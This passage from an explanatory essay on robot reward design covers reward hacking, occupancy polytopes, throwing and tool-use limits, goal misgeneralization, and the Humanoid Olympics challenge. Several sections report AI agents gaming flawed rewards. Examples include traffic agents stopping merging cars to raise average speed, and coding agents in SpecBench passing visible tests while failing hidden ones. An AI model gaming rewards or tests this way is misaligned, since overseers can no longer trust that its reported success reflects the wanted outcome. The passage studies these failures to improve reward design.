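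A reward can pass the ranking test by scoring successes highest and still make a failure more common during training. *CriticHack* explains why its robot opened the wrong drawer by comparing those attempts with the ones they replaced. Most of the untrained policy's attempts achieved very little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above them, so training made it more common, along with real successes. A training run that stops early may still be replacing poor attempts with mediocre ones. A correct ranking at the top therefore shows where training should end up if it goes on long enough, but it is a weaker guide to how the robot will behave after 40 rounds.

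### Why the definition depends on what the robot can do

The definition compares only behaviours that the robot can perform, so the same reward can be sound for one robot and faulty for another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built this dependence into the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the rewards rank some two policies in the set, π and π′, in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). One reward can be the designed reward, and the other a score for what the designers want.

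Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the designed reward gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen earns nothing and is worth 2. The designed reward and the owner's reward rank these two behaviours in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

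If the robot's battery lasts for only one room (a condition added here to Skalse and colleagues' example), it can clean the attic, the bedroom, the kitchen or nothing. The designed reward is highest for cleaning the attic, and the owner likes any one room cleaned as much as another, so the reward and the owner never rank two options in opposite orders. The reward is crude, but it does no harm with this battery. With a battery that lasts for two rooms, the conflict returns. The robot can then earn its full point by cleaning the attic and stopping, although it could have cleaned another room as well.

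Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, almost any imperfect reward is hackable. The only exceptions are rewards that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and rewards that give every policy the same score. The argument is simplest if the robot may choose at random how to behave before each run. Suppose the shelf robot has its original reward and never drops a box. Filling the low shelf with everything earns 100 points and gets 35 boxes right. Sorting 70 boxes and putting the other 30 on the low shelf also earns 100 points, but gets 70 right. A robot that sorts this way for three deliveries out of four, chosen at random, and does nothing for the fourth averages 75 points and 52.5 boxes right. It earns less than a robot that fills the low shelf, but does more of what the designers want. Whenever two rewards differ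 on how good a policy is relative to the best and the worst, some mixture like this will lead them to rank two policies in opposite orders.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that some reward always ranks the policies differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two, provided the policies don't all behave identically. So whether a reward is safe to optimise depends on which policies are in the set, and a robot's body partly determines that.

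Skalse and colleagues stress that a reward can be hackable in this sense without ever being hacked, and they call their definition arguably too strict. Few designers would worry about a robot that idles through every fourth delivery, because nothing in training favours that policy. The definition of a reward-design failure is more lenient here because it compares unwanted behaviour only with the best wanted behaviour, but it is stricter about ties, which Skalse and colleagues do not count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later applied the Skalse definition to only two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy.

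### More capable learners and stronger bodies

If faults in a reward can stay hidden because a robot can't exploit them, a more capable robot should expose some of them. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true objective. They varied capability mainly through the size of the neural network, which they changed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As further checks, they varied the training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

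With five of the nine rewards, true performance fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those, the fall came suddenly at a particular network size. In one traffic setting, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the wait on the ramp made the average journey longer.

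The checks that varied the agent's actions and observations are the closest to a change of hardware. In the traffic setting, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's acceleration commands to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the agent earned about the same designed reward but did worse on the true objective. In the COVID setting, more testing gave the agent better information, and true performance fell slightly. Each result comes from one setting, and neither involves a robot, so they only modestly support a claim about robot hardware.

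More capability did no harm under the other four rewards. In Riverraid, one reward was for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points. A flawed reward does damage only if the agent's new abilities help it better exploit the flaw.

A later test on coding agents suggests the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests of single features. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between the two scores shrank as capability rose. The gap never reached zero, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close it.

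The two results conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues' agents had only the reward to guide them, while the coding agents could also read what the designers wanted, and stronger models are better at following a specification. The gap in *SpecBench* may also reflect both gaming and inability, since a weak model that passes the simple tests and fails the combined ones may have cheated or may be unable to write an operating system. Zhao and colleagues showed that a correct program exists for every task, but not that each model could have written it. Their result is therefore weak evidence that capability makes a flawed reward safer, though it does show that more capable systems don't always exploit a flawed reward more.

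A longer arm or a stronger motor lets a robot carry out new policies, and a reward that ranked the old policies correctly may rank the new ones wrongly. Suppose the example robot has a 0.7 m arm and receives only boxes that belong on the middle shelf. Its designers give a point for each box that comes to rest at 1.2 m or higher. The middle shelf is the only one within reach that qualifies, so the reward works. If the team then fits a 1.2 m arm, the robot can also reach the top shelf, where a box earns the same point. When some boxes end up there, the team may well blame the new arm, although the reward was already faulty before the upgrade.

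## Why no reward can produce what the body cannot do

If a robot's arm is too short to reach the top shelf, raising the reward for placing a box there won't help. The reward affects the world only by changing which policy the robot ends up with, and every policy has to work with the same arm.

The argument has three premises:

1. The robot acts only through the commands that its policy can issue.
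2. The dynamics turn those commands into outcomes, and they do not depend on the reward.
3. Training on a reward only selects among policies.

If no policy reaches an outcome, the policy that training selects doesn't reach it either, so the outcome has probability zero under every reward.

The premises separate policy from dynamics at the same point as the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto give the voltages applied to a robot arm's motors as an example of an action in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They also say, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *The definition of self*, that the motors should usually count as part of the environment.

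### The mathematics

An *occupancy measure* is a list of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the entry for situation s and action a under a policy π as

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P is the probability that the robot is in situation s and takes action a at step t. The discount factor γ makes later visits count for less. If γ is 0.9, a visit at step 0 counts as 1 and a visit at step 10 counts as about 0.35.

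Not every list of numbers is an occupancy measure, because a robot can't be in a situation more often than it starts or arrives there. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write this condition as

d(s′) = α(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a).

Here d(s′) is the total discounted visits to situation s′, α(s′) is the probability of starting there, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′. The sum covers every situation and action. Any list of non-negative numbers that meets this condition for every situation is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing each entry η(s, a) by the total for situation s gives that policy's probability of taking action a there.

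The condition contains the starting point, the discount factor and the dynamics, but no reward. Let s′ be the situation in which a box rests on the top shelf. The delivery doesn't start in s′, so α(s′) = 0. With the short arm, no command leads to s′ from any situation the robot can get into, so the arrivals are zero too. Therefore d(s′) = 0 for every policy, whatever the reward.

The achievable occupancy measures form a *convex polytope*, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners, usually in many dimensions. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, which a robot can achieve by choosing one of those policies at random before it starts.

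The expected total reward is Σ R(s, a) η(s, a), where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s and η is the occupancy measure. For a fixed reward, this sum is linear in η, and a linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner. Changing the reward can change which corner is best, but it does not change the polytope.

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A controller has three actions and two targets:

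| Action | Chance of reaching target 1 | Chance of reaching target 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose target 1 is worth u points and target 2 is worth v, both positive. The expected rewards are then 0.6u for a₁, 0.8v for a₂ and 0.5u + 0.5v for a₃. The best action is a₁ if u is more than five times v, a₂ if v is more than five-thirds of u, and a₃ in between. The designer can select any of these actions by choosing u and v, but no choice makes the controller reach target 1 more than 60% of the time.

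Researchers who study rewards use the same separation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) define an "admissible occupancy polytope" from the dynamics, the discount factor and the starting probabilities, and use the reward only to choose a point in it. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study how one party can steer another by adding rewards, as when a network defender lures an attacker towards decoys. The added rewards change the attacker's best response but not the set of valid occupancy measures.

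The polytope also helps explain why a flawed reward can seem sound early in training. Karwowski and colleagues describe training as a path through the polytope that raises the designed reward as steeply as possible. If the designed reward and the true objective point in roughly the same direction, the path improves both at first. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, and the designed reward may then keep rising while the true objective gets worse. This happened in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated worlds and randomly drawn rewards. The faces come from the dynamics, so a robot's body partly determines where the path turns.

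The polytope is an idealisation. It requires a policy that can respond to the full situation and a finite number of situations and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously. According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), polynomial inequalities describe the achievable set when a robot has limited sensing and no memory, so the set can have curved surfaces. The impossibility argument still works for such a robot, because a robot with the same body and perfect sensors could do anything it can do. Poor sensing can therefore only shrink the set of achievable outcomes.

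### When the chance is small but not zero

The same reasoning applies to outcomes that are unlikely rather than impossible. If the best possible policy achieves an outcome with probability p, no reward can produce it with a higher probability, because training can only select from the same set of policies.

In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) apply this limit to a principal with an unlimited budget who pays an agent to reach a target. They require the payments to make the agent reach the target with the highest probability that any policy allows, rather than with certainty, and at the lowest cost. Even an unlimited budget can't raise that maximum probability.

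An engineer can calculate the highest probability of success any policy can achieve, and find the situations where it is zero, without using a reward. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) describes a standard two-stage calculation. Graph methods first find the situations from which no policy can reach the target, using only information about which situations can follow others. Linear programming then finds the highest probability of success from each remaining situation.

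### A bonus for the top shelf

Suppose the constructed robot's gripper opens only when the arm is still, so the robot can place boxes but not throw them. A delivery of 100 boxes arrives, all labelled for the top shelf. The designers would accept the boxes on the low shelf, where a person can collect them later, and they give 1 point for each box left there. They give a bonus of b points instead for each box on the top shelf. To keep the sums simple, suppose the robot can now place boxes on the low shelf without dropping any.

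A policy's expected score is the average number of boxes it puts on the low shelf, plus the bonus b times the average number it puts on the top shelf. No policy puts any boxes on the top shelf, so the second term is always zero. A policy that fills the low shelf scores 100 and one that drops half the boxes scores 50, whether the bonus is 1, 1,000 or 1,000,000. The bonus therefore can't change how the policies rank.

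The bonus wouldn't affect training either. If the team trained the robot twice with the same random numbers, once with a bonus of 1 and once with a bonus of 1,000,000, both runs would produce the same policy, because no attempt would earn the bonus. An observer therefore couldn't work out the size of the bonus from the robot's behaviour. This is an example of what Kim and colleagues note more generally, that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

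All this assumes that the robot earns the bonus only when a box is actually on the top shelf. If the reward is based on camera images, the robot might also earn the bonus by holding a box up in front of the shelf. It may be able to do that, so a larger bonus could change its behaviour without putting a box on the shelf.

### Letting the robot throw

Now suppose the team lets the gripper open while the arm is moving. The robot can then throw boxes, so the top shelf is no longer strictly out of reach. A box released 1.5 m above the floor must be rising at about 3.1 m/s to reach 2.0 m, and it must then stay on the shelf. Suppose the best throwing policy lands 1 box in 100, and the other 99 fall to the floor and earn no reward.

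With a bonus of b points, a throw earns b/100 points on average, while placing the box on the low shelf always earns 1 point. Throwing therefore earns more on average once b exceeds 100.

| Bonus | Expected score for placing 100 boxes on the low shelf | Expected score for throwing 100 boxes | Average number of thrown boxes that land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
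| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With a bonus of 1,000, the best policy throws every box. In about 37% of deliveries, no box lands on the shelf. Raising the bonus to 1,000,000 makes the average score a thousand times higher but puts no more boxes on the shelf.

With a bonus of 50, the reward worked. It favoured placing the boxes on the low shelf, which the designers would also prefer to having 99 boxes on the floor. Raising the bonus above 100 creates a new reward-design failure. The team could easily make this mistake, because the top shelf stays empty at bonuses of 10 and 50, and 500 may seem the obvious next step.

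At a bonus of exactly 100, placing and throwing earn the same on average, so the reward doesn't determine which one the robot learns. Savas and colleagues discuss a similar tie. Their agent loses 1 point by moving towards the target, so an incentive of 1 from the principal leaves it indifferent between moving and staying put. The principal has to offer more than 1, but there is no smallest offer that works, because any offer above 1 could be slightly reduced and still be enough.

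The designers could stop the robot from throwing boxes by subtracting points for each fallen box, but the penalty can't make the throws more accurate. With a penalty of c points, throwing scores higher only if 0.01b − 0.99c is greater than 1, so b has to exceed 100 + 99c. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 199, and a penalty of 10 raises it to 1,090.

If failure carries no penalty, trying for an outcome with probability p is worth more on average than a sure point once its bonus exceeds 1/p. This threshold grows without limit as p approaches zero, and at zero no bonus is large enough. Engineers may believe that p is zero when it is only very small, and a huge bonus for the outcome is harmless only if they are right. A bonus of 1,000,000, for example, exceeds the threshold for any outcome with a probability above one in a million.

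### Throwing, climbing and asking for help

A robot acts only through its commands, but its designers can easily miss ways those commands could produce an outcome.

One success in 100 throws would be poor for a robot designed to throw. In *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019), a robot arm picked objects out of a bin and threw them into boxes beyond its maximum reach with 85% accuracy. In *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (Kasaei, Voncina and Kasaei, 2026), a real robot threw a sneaker into a basket in a space with three obstacles, succeeding in 12 to 18 of 20 throws depending on the size of the basket and how the policy represented the obstacles. The best success rate in simulation, with a milk box and at most one obstacle, was 97%.

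If a robot lands 14 throws out of 20, throwing has the higher expected reward once the bonus exceeds only about 1.43 times the guaranteed reward. The robot would then miss 30% of its throws, which might be fine for sorting waste but unacceptable for stocking glass jars. Neither robot was throwing boxes up onto a shelf, so we can't use their success rates to predict what the constructed robot could do. They do show that we can't work out where an object might end up from the arm's length alone.

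A robot may also be able to extend its reach by climbing. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged Spot robot with an arm the task of fetching an object from a shelf beyond its reach. Spot could reach it by stepping onto a platform that was high enough and fit between two obstacles. The candidates included milk crates, a stepping stool and a laundry basket. The researchers' software simulated altered versions of a known platform to learn which features mattered, then identified two-thirds of the suitable platforms on average. This figure measures how well the software chose platforms, not how reliably Spot fetched the object.

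If its shoulder had to stay 0.4 m back from the top shelf, the constructed robot would need a platform at least 0.43 m high. It would also need a ramp, since it moves on wheels. A crate that extends Spot's reach would therefore not help it.

Tools can extend a robot's reach sideways too. In another experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, a robot arm used objects such as a walking cane to pull in something outside its workspace. A crowbar was long enough but too heavy for the arm, so the arm's strength limited which tools it could use. The order of actions can matter as well. In a task from *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, a robot has to use a hook to fetch a cube from beyond its reach. It can't hold both at once, so it has to drag the cube closer, put the hook down and then pick up the cube. An engineer who considered only direct grasps would wrongly call the task impossible.

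Robots can also ask people for help. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* describes CoBots, which move around office buildings on their own but have no arms, so they ask people to handle objects for them. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study where people played household robots, the assistive robot could not reach the shelf for clean tableware and needed a person's physical help. If the constructed robot could play a spoken request and a shop worker agreed six times in ten, it could get a box onto the top shelf with a probability of at least 0.6.

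These cases change what counts as impossible. Geometry can prove that the robot can't place a box at 2.0 m with its own arm while standing on the floor. The claim that the robot can't get a box onto the top shelf is much broader, and to defend it an engineer has to consider every object and person within the robot's reach or earshot. The argument still holds because climbing, throwing and speaking all begin with commands. Adding them enlarges the reachable set, but an outcome outside the larger set still has probability zero under every reward.

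A team could use a physical limit to restrict the robot on purpose. If the gripper can't open while the arm is moving, and no software command can override that, the robot can't throw boxes however large the bonus is. A penalty for dropped boxes gives weaker protection, because a large enough bonus can outweigh it.

### Bodies that change

The reward may affect the dynamics indirectly if engineers use it to choose the body, for example by simulating several arm lengths and building the one that scores highest. Wu and colleagues distinguish reward design, which changes only the reward, from environment design, which can also change the dynamics. A longer arm would give the robot a new polytope, but no reward can provide the benefits of that arm until engineers build it.

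The case is harder when a policy changes the robot's body as it runs. Zeng and colleagues point out that repeated throwing can reduce the friction on a gripper's fingers, so a reward that favours throwing can leave the robot less capable later. Suppose this halves the constructed robot's success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The threshold for throwing then doubles from 100 points to 200, and the robot may also have more trouble holding boxes for the low shelf.

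A reward can also help a robot preserve its hardware. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) describes a learning method that balances finishing a task against the tool's remaining useful life. Ségas and colleagues' penalty for motor heat let a four-legged robot walk for much longer. These rewards worked by selecting policies that were easier on the hardware, not by improving the hardware itself.

Engineers can usually model wear by making it part of the situation. Holding a box with new finger pads and holding one with worn pads then become separate situations, and the dynamics include the probability that a throw leads from one to the other. Those probabilities can stay fixed even as the pads wear out, so the total probability of getting a box onto the top shelf, counting every stage of wear, still has a maximum that doesn't depend on the reward.

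Measuring wear can also help the robot work around it. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) reports on policies that receive information about each joint's condition. On simulated arm tasks with degraded joints, these policies succeeded 5.9 to 15.2 percentage points more often than the ordinary controller. Policies trained with the same degradation but without this information did worse than those that had it. Some of the apparent loss of ability therefore came from the policy rather than the joints.

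Listing every relevant situation is harder when people respond to the robot. Suppose the robot's policy always leaves the top shelf empty, so the staff lower the shelf to 1.5 m. The robot may then be able to fill it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a framework for such cases, where deploying a policy can change both the transition probabilities and the reward. The probabilities in the condition for a valid occupancy measure then depend on the policy, so the achievable set may not be a polytope.

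One method is to train a policy for the current conditions, deploy it, see how the conditions change and train again. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that a version of this process converges to a stable policy if the dynamics and the reward respond smoothly to the robot's behaviour. This policy suits the conditions it creates, but a different policy might create better ones. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier research on this problem aimed for stable policies, which can be suboptimal.

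Here the impossibility argument has to be adjusted so that each policy is judged under the conditions it brings about, including any changes people make in response. If the top shelf stays out of reach under every policy judged this way, no reward can get it filled by changing the policy. But measuring the arm and the shelf once no longer proves this, because the shelf might move. People might also respond directly to the reward. For example, the staff might read about the bonus and lower the shelf to help the robot earn it. The reward would then affect the dynamics without going through the policy, and the second premise would be false.

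### Rewards that make learning easier

Changing a reward sometimes leads to a success that the robot had never achieved before, as with Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm. The policy that stacked the bricks was possible from the start, and the new reward helped the training program find it, so training was still only selecting among policies.

Kasaei and colleagues' reward for throwing lets the training program rank misses even before any throw has landed in the basket. A throw earns 1 point if the object lands in the basket and nothing if it moves an obstacle. Other throws earn partial credit according to their distance d from the target, given by 0.9e^(−100d²) + 0.1e^(−2d²). The reward also includes a penalty if the object ends up farther from the basket than it started. With distances in metres and no penalty, a miss by 10 cm earns about 0.43 points, a miss by 50 cm earns 0.06 and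 a miss by 1 m earns 0.01.

The partial credit doesn't make the arm faster or the gripper more precise. If the basket were too far away for any throw, the robot could learn to throw as close to it as possible, and its score would improve without a single success. A rising score under a shaped reward is therefore weak evidence that the robot can do the whole task. (In some cases, shaping provably leaves the best policies unchanged, as Wu and colleagues note in describing a 1999 result by Ng and others.)

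The training setup can also exclude policies the body could carry out. A person first guided Kasaei and colleagues' robot through a throw, and the learned policy then adjusted four numbers: the shoulder's starting and final angles, the moment of release and the movement's duration. Zeng and colleagues fixed the height of release, its distance from the robot's base and an upward angle of 45 degrees, and left the policy to choose the speed. These restrictions make learning easier and safer, but they rule out throws that need, for example, a steeper angle.

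A robot that can't land a box on a high shelf may still have an arm capable of the throw. If every successful throw needs an angle that the policy can't choose, changing the reward won't help. The team would have to let the policy control the angle too, which requires new software and more training but no new hardware.

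## When the body could do it but the robot has not learned to

In a learning failure, the robot's body can perform the wanted behaviour and the designed reward scores it highest, but training ends with some other policy. A team that considers only reward and hardware faults will overlook this possibility, so if it checks the reward and finds nothing wrong, it will blame the hardware.

Training alone can make a large difference to what a robot arm achieves. In *LaGarNet*, Kadi, Oyekan and Terzić (2026) compared ways of training a single arm to flatten crumpled clothes by picking up a point on the cloth and putting it down elsewhere. On simulated long-sleeved garments, with 20 moves allowed, ordinary trial-and-error training succeeded in 2 of 30 trials and copying human demonstrations in 13 of 30. Their own method, which learns to predict how the cloth will move, succeeded in 23 of 30.

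The new method also used a new reward, which may explain some of the gain, but none of the gain came from the arm. People who chose the moves under the same one-armed constraint flattened the garments very well. Kadi and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was reasoning about cloth, not the hardware.

### Why training misses a behaviour

Training can reinforce only what the robot has tried. With the corrected reward and a 1.2 m arm, the constructed robot has to grip, lift, stretch and release correctly to earn its first point for the top shelf. If the untrained robot gets each step right by accident 1 time in 20, it gets all four right once in 160,000 attempts on average. At one attempt a minute, day and night, the first point takes an average of 111 days, and there is a 37% chance that 160,000 attempts produce no success. A simulator running 1,000 copies of the robot at the same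 pace would make that many attempts in under three hours. A team with a good simulator may therefore be able to train a task that is impractical to learn on one physical robot.

Kadi and colleagues had this problem with cloth, because random moves rarely bring a garment close to flat. They trained a rough imitator on 50 human demonstrations and mixed its attempts half and half with random ones. The imitator often got the garment close to flat without finishing, which gave the main program examples of the situations it most needed to learn about.

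A robot can also get stuck using a mediocre method when a better one is available. Suppose the shelf robot learns to hold boxes by the front edge and gets 60% of them onto the middle shelf. Holding them by the sides would work 95% of the time, but every grip in between works less than 30% of the time. Most training programs change a policy in small steps, and here any small step from the front-edge grip towards the side grip lowers the score. More training of the same kind will only refine the front-edge grip. The score then levels off at 60%, which looks to the team much like a mechanical limit of the gripper.

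Too little data is another cause, especially for robots that learn from demonstrations. These robots may have no hand-written reward, but their training still scores a policy by how closely its commands match a person's. If the person did the task properly, a perfect copy would score highest, so a poor copy is a learning failure in the same sense. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robot-learning company Physical Intelligence, shows how much data matters. The company adapted a model already trained on large amounts of robot data to a set of household tasks, and the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. When the company started instead from a standard model of images and text that had not been trained on robot data, the robots never succeeded and got an average of 9% of the way through a task.

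### Rewarded correctly, learned wrongly

Sometimes training rewards the right thing, but the resulting policy still pursues something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

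Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Further experiments suggested that the program had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a policy keeps its skills in new surroundings but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. In a capability failure in the video game CoinRun, by contrast, the character dies or gets stuck. The paper's formal test compares two probabilities for the observed behaviour, one averaged over policies that pursue some reward and the other over arbitrary policies. Goal misgeneralization requires the first probability to be higher while the score on the intended reward is low. The researchers could calculate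 both probabilities only in a very small world, so in CoinRun they relied on watching what the character did.

The reward in CoinRun was sound, but fetching the coin and running right both earned 10 points in the training levels. If we counted only those levels, this would be a reward-design failure. It makes more sense to count every level where the designers want the program to work, and across all of those, fetching the coin earns more. The repair also suggests that the reward was not at fault. Langosco and colleagues left it unchanged and placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and the program went for the coin far more reliably.

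The shelf robot could fail in the same way. Suppose its designers give points only for boxes on the correct shelf, but every low-shelf box in training is brown and every middle-shelf box is blue. The robot may learn to sort by colour. In a shop with mixed colours, it would place boxes neatly on the wrong shelves. The team would probably start rewriting the reward, even though it was already correct.

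### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Reward shaping gives a robot points for progress, so the robot may learn to collect those points without ever finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998, when their learning program rode a simulated bicycle in a loop because it earned points for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for situations that seem closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

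F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once. The total bonus is therefore γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of the attempt, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The starting situation doesn't depend on the policy, so the bonus changes every policy's expected score by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was.

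Suppose the shelf robot has a 1.2 m arm, rewards are not discounted, and the potential is the height of the box in metres. Lifting a box from the floor to 1.2 m earns 1.2 points and lowering it again loses them, so waving boxes in the air earns nothing overall. But if the robot keeps the points for height when the attempt ends, a box labelled for the low shelf earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points there and 2.0 points on the top shelf, so the wrong shelf scores higher. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the attempt removes the points for height, and the totals return to 1 and 0.

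The bonus helps because it arrives during the attempt. A training program that used only the total reward for each attempt would not benefit from it, but many programs estimate how promising each situation is as they go. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several such programs, adding the bonus leads to the same updates as starting with estimates based on the potential. The bonus in effect gives the program a first guess, which experience can correct, although a bad guess can slow learning.

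Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus without this form changes the best policy for some combination of dynamics and original reward. A designer who knows the dynamics can still use other bonuses, but has to check them case by case. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

### The Humanoid Olympics

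Even experienced roboticists can mistake a learning problem for a hardware problem. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged others to get robots to do 15 everyday tasks, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning. The robot had to work by itself and take no more than ten times as long as Holson had, and the attempt had to be shown in one unedited video at normal speed.

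Holson started by listing what most robots of the time lacked, including force sensing at the wrist, touch sensing, fine finger control and precision better than 1 to 3 cm, and he meant the tasks to require some of them. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to need force sensing, and had thought the hardest tasks might take a year or a year and a half.

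Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including both of those, without any force sensing. Holson explains that a camera near the fingers lets the policy estimate forces from images, which show the rubber on the fingers bending when the robot grips something and the bread giving way under the knife. Holson admitted to having "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. Holson had doubted that most robot hands could make the sliding fingertip motion that people use to open a dog bag, but Physical Intelligence's robot opened one with a gripper.

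Physical Intelligence showed that a robot can use a key without force sensing, but not that it can do so with one hand. In the original task, someone drops the keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to line up the right one without putting them down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it round. In a follow-up post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson still lists a one-handed version as unclaimed.

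The robots also failed often, with an average success rate of 52%. The same robots sometimes succeeded, so these failures don't show that the tasks are physically impossible. Some may reflect a graded limit, if even the best policy would often fumble with these grippers. But the company collected under nine hours of data for most tasks and says it did not do everything it could to raise the success rate, so better training would probably prevent many of the failures. Holson expects progress to be slow, because a new table, new lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and each step towards wider use seems to take about ten times as much data.

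### A sleeve and an orange

Physical Intelligence judged two of the gold-medal tasks physically impossible for its robot. One was to turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out and then hang up the shirt. The company did not believe its robot could do this, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, but said the next version of the hardware should fix the problem.

The gripper's width is a good reason to rule out reaching inside the sleeve, but a claim of impossibility has to rule out every policy. A person can turn a sleeve without putting a hand inside, by gathering it into a ring and pulling the cuff through. That would be hard, perhaps impossible, with two blunt grippers and a loose shirt, but the company's stated reason doesn't address it.

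Evidence from other laundry robots doesn't settle the question. *Right-Side-Out* (2025) describes using a two-armed robot with simple grippers to turn garments right side out, but the research covers only sleeveless ones. Electronics360 reports that Isaac 0, a home laundry-folding robot, can't turn garments right side out. The report gives no reason, so the limit could be in the robot's hands or its training.

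The other task was to peel an orange without tools. The company was more definite about this one, calling it impossible with its gripper, but gave no reason or measurement. Its robot peeled an orange with a metal tool, which broke Holson's rules. This shows that the arms could make the movements and the policy could keep track of the remaining peel, but not whether the bare gripper could break the skin, for example by pinching it or pressing it against an edge.

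A later report suggests that some robot hands can peel an orange without tools. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) says that a robot from ROBOTERA, whose Chinese name is translated in the title as "Star Moving Era", had done so by April 2026. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives its time as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. Holson's follow-up post lists the tool-free orange task as unclaimed, but the post is undated and may be older than the GMT8 Press report.

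If the report is right, a robot can peel an orange, though not necessarily Physical Intelligence's robot. ROBOTERA (2026) advertises its own dexterous hand, but neither account states which hand peeled the orange. Success with a many-jointed hand would fit the judgement that the simple gripper was the obstacle, while success with a similar gripper would seriously weaken that judgement.

Physical Intelligence's list of publications, which runs to October 2026, includes nothing on a new gripper or a second attempt at either task, so both judgements rest on the company's word. Its researchers generally hold that robotics lacks intelligence rather than hardware, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, so they weren't simply repeating their usual view when they blamed the gripper. But blaming the gripper also avoids blaming the company's software. The reason given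 for the sleeve judgement is one that someone could check with a ruler and a shirt, while the orange judgement is little more than an expert opinion.

### Dividing up the shortfall

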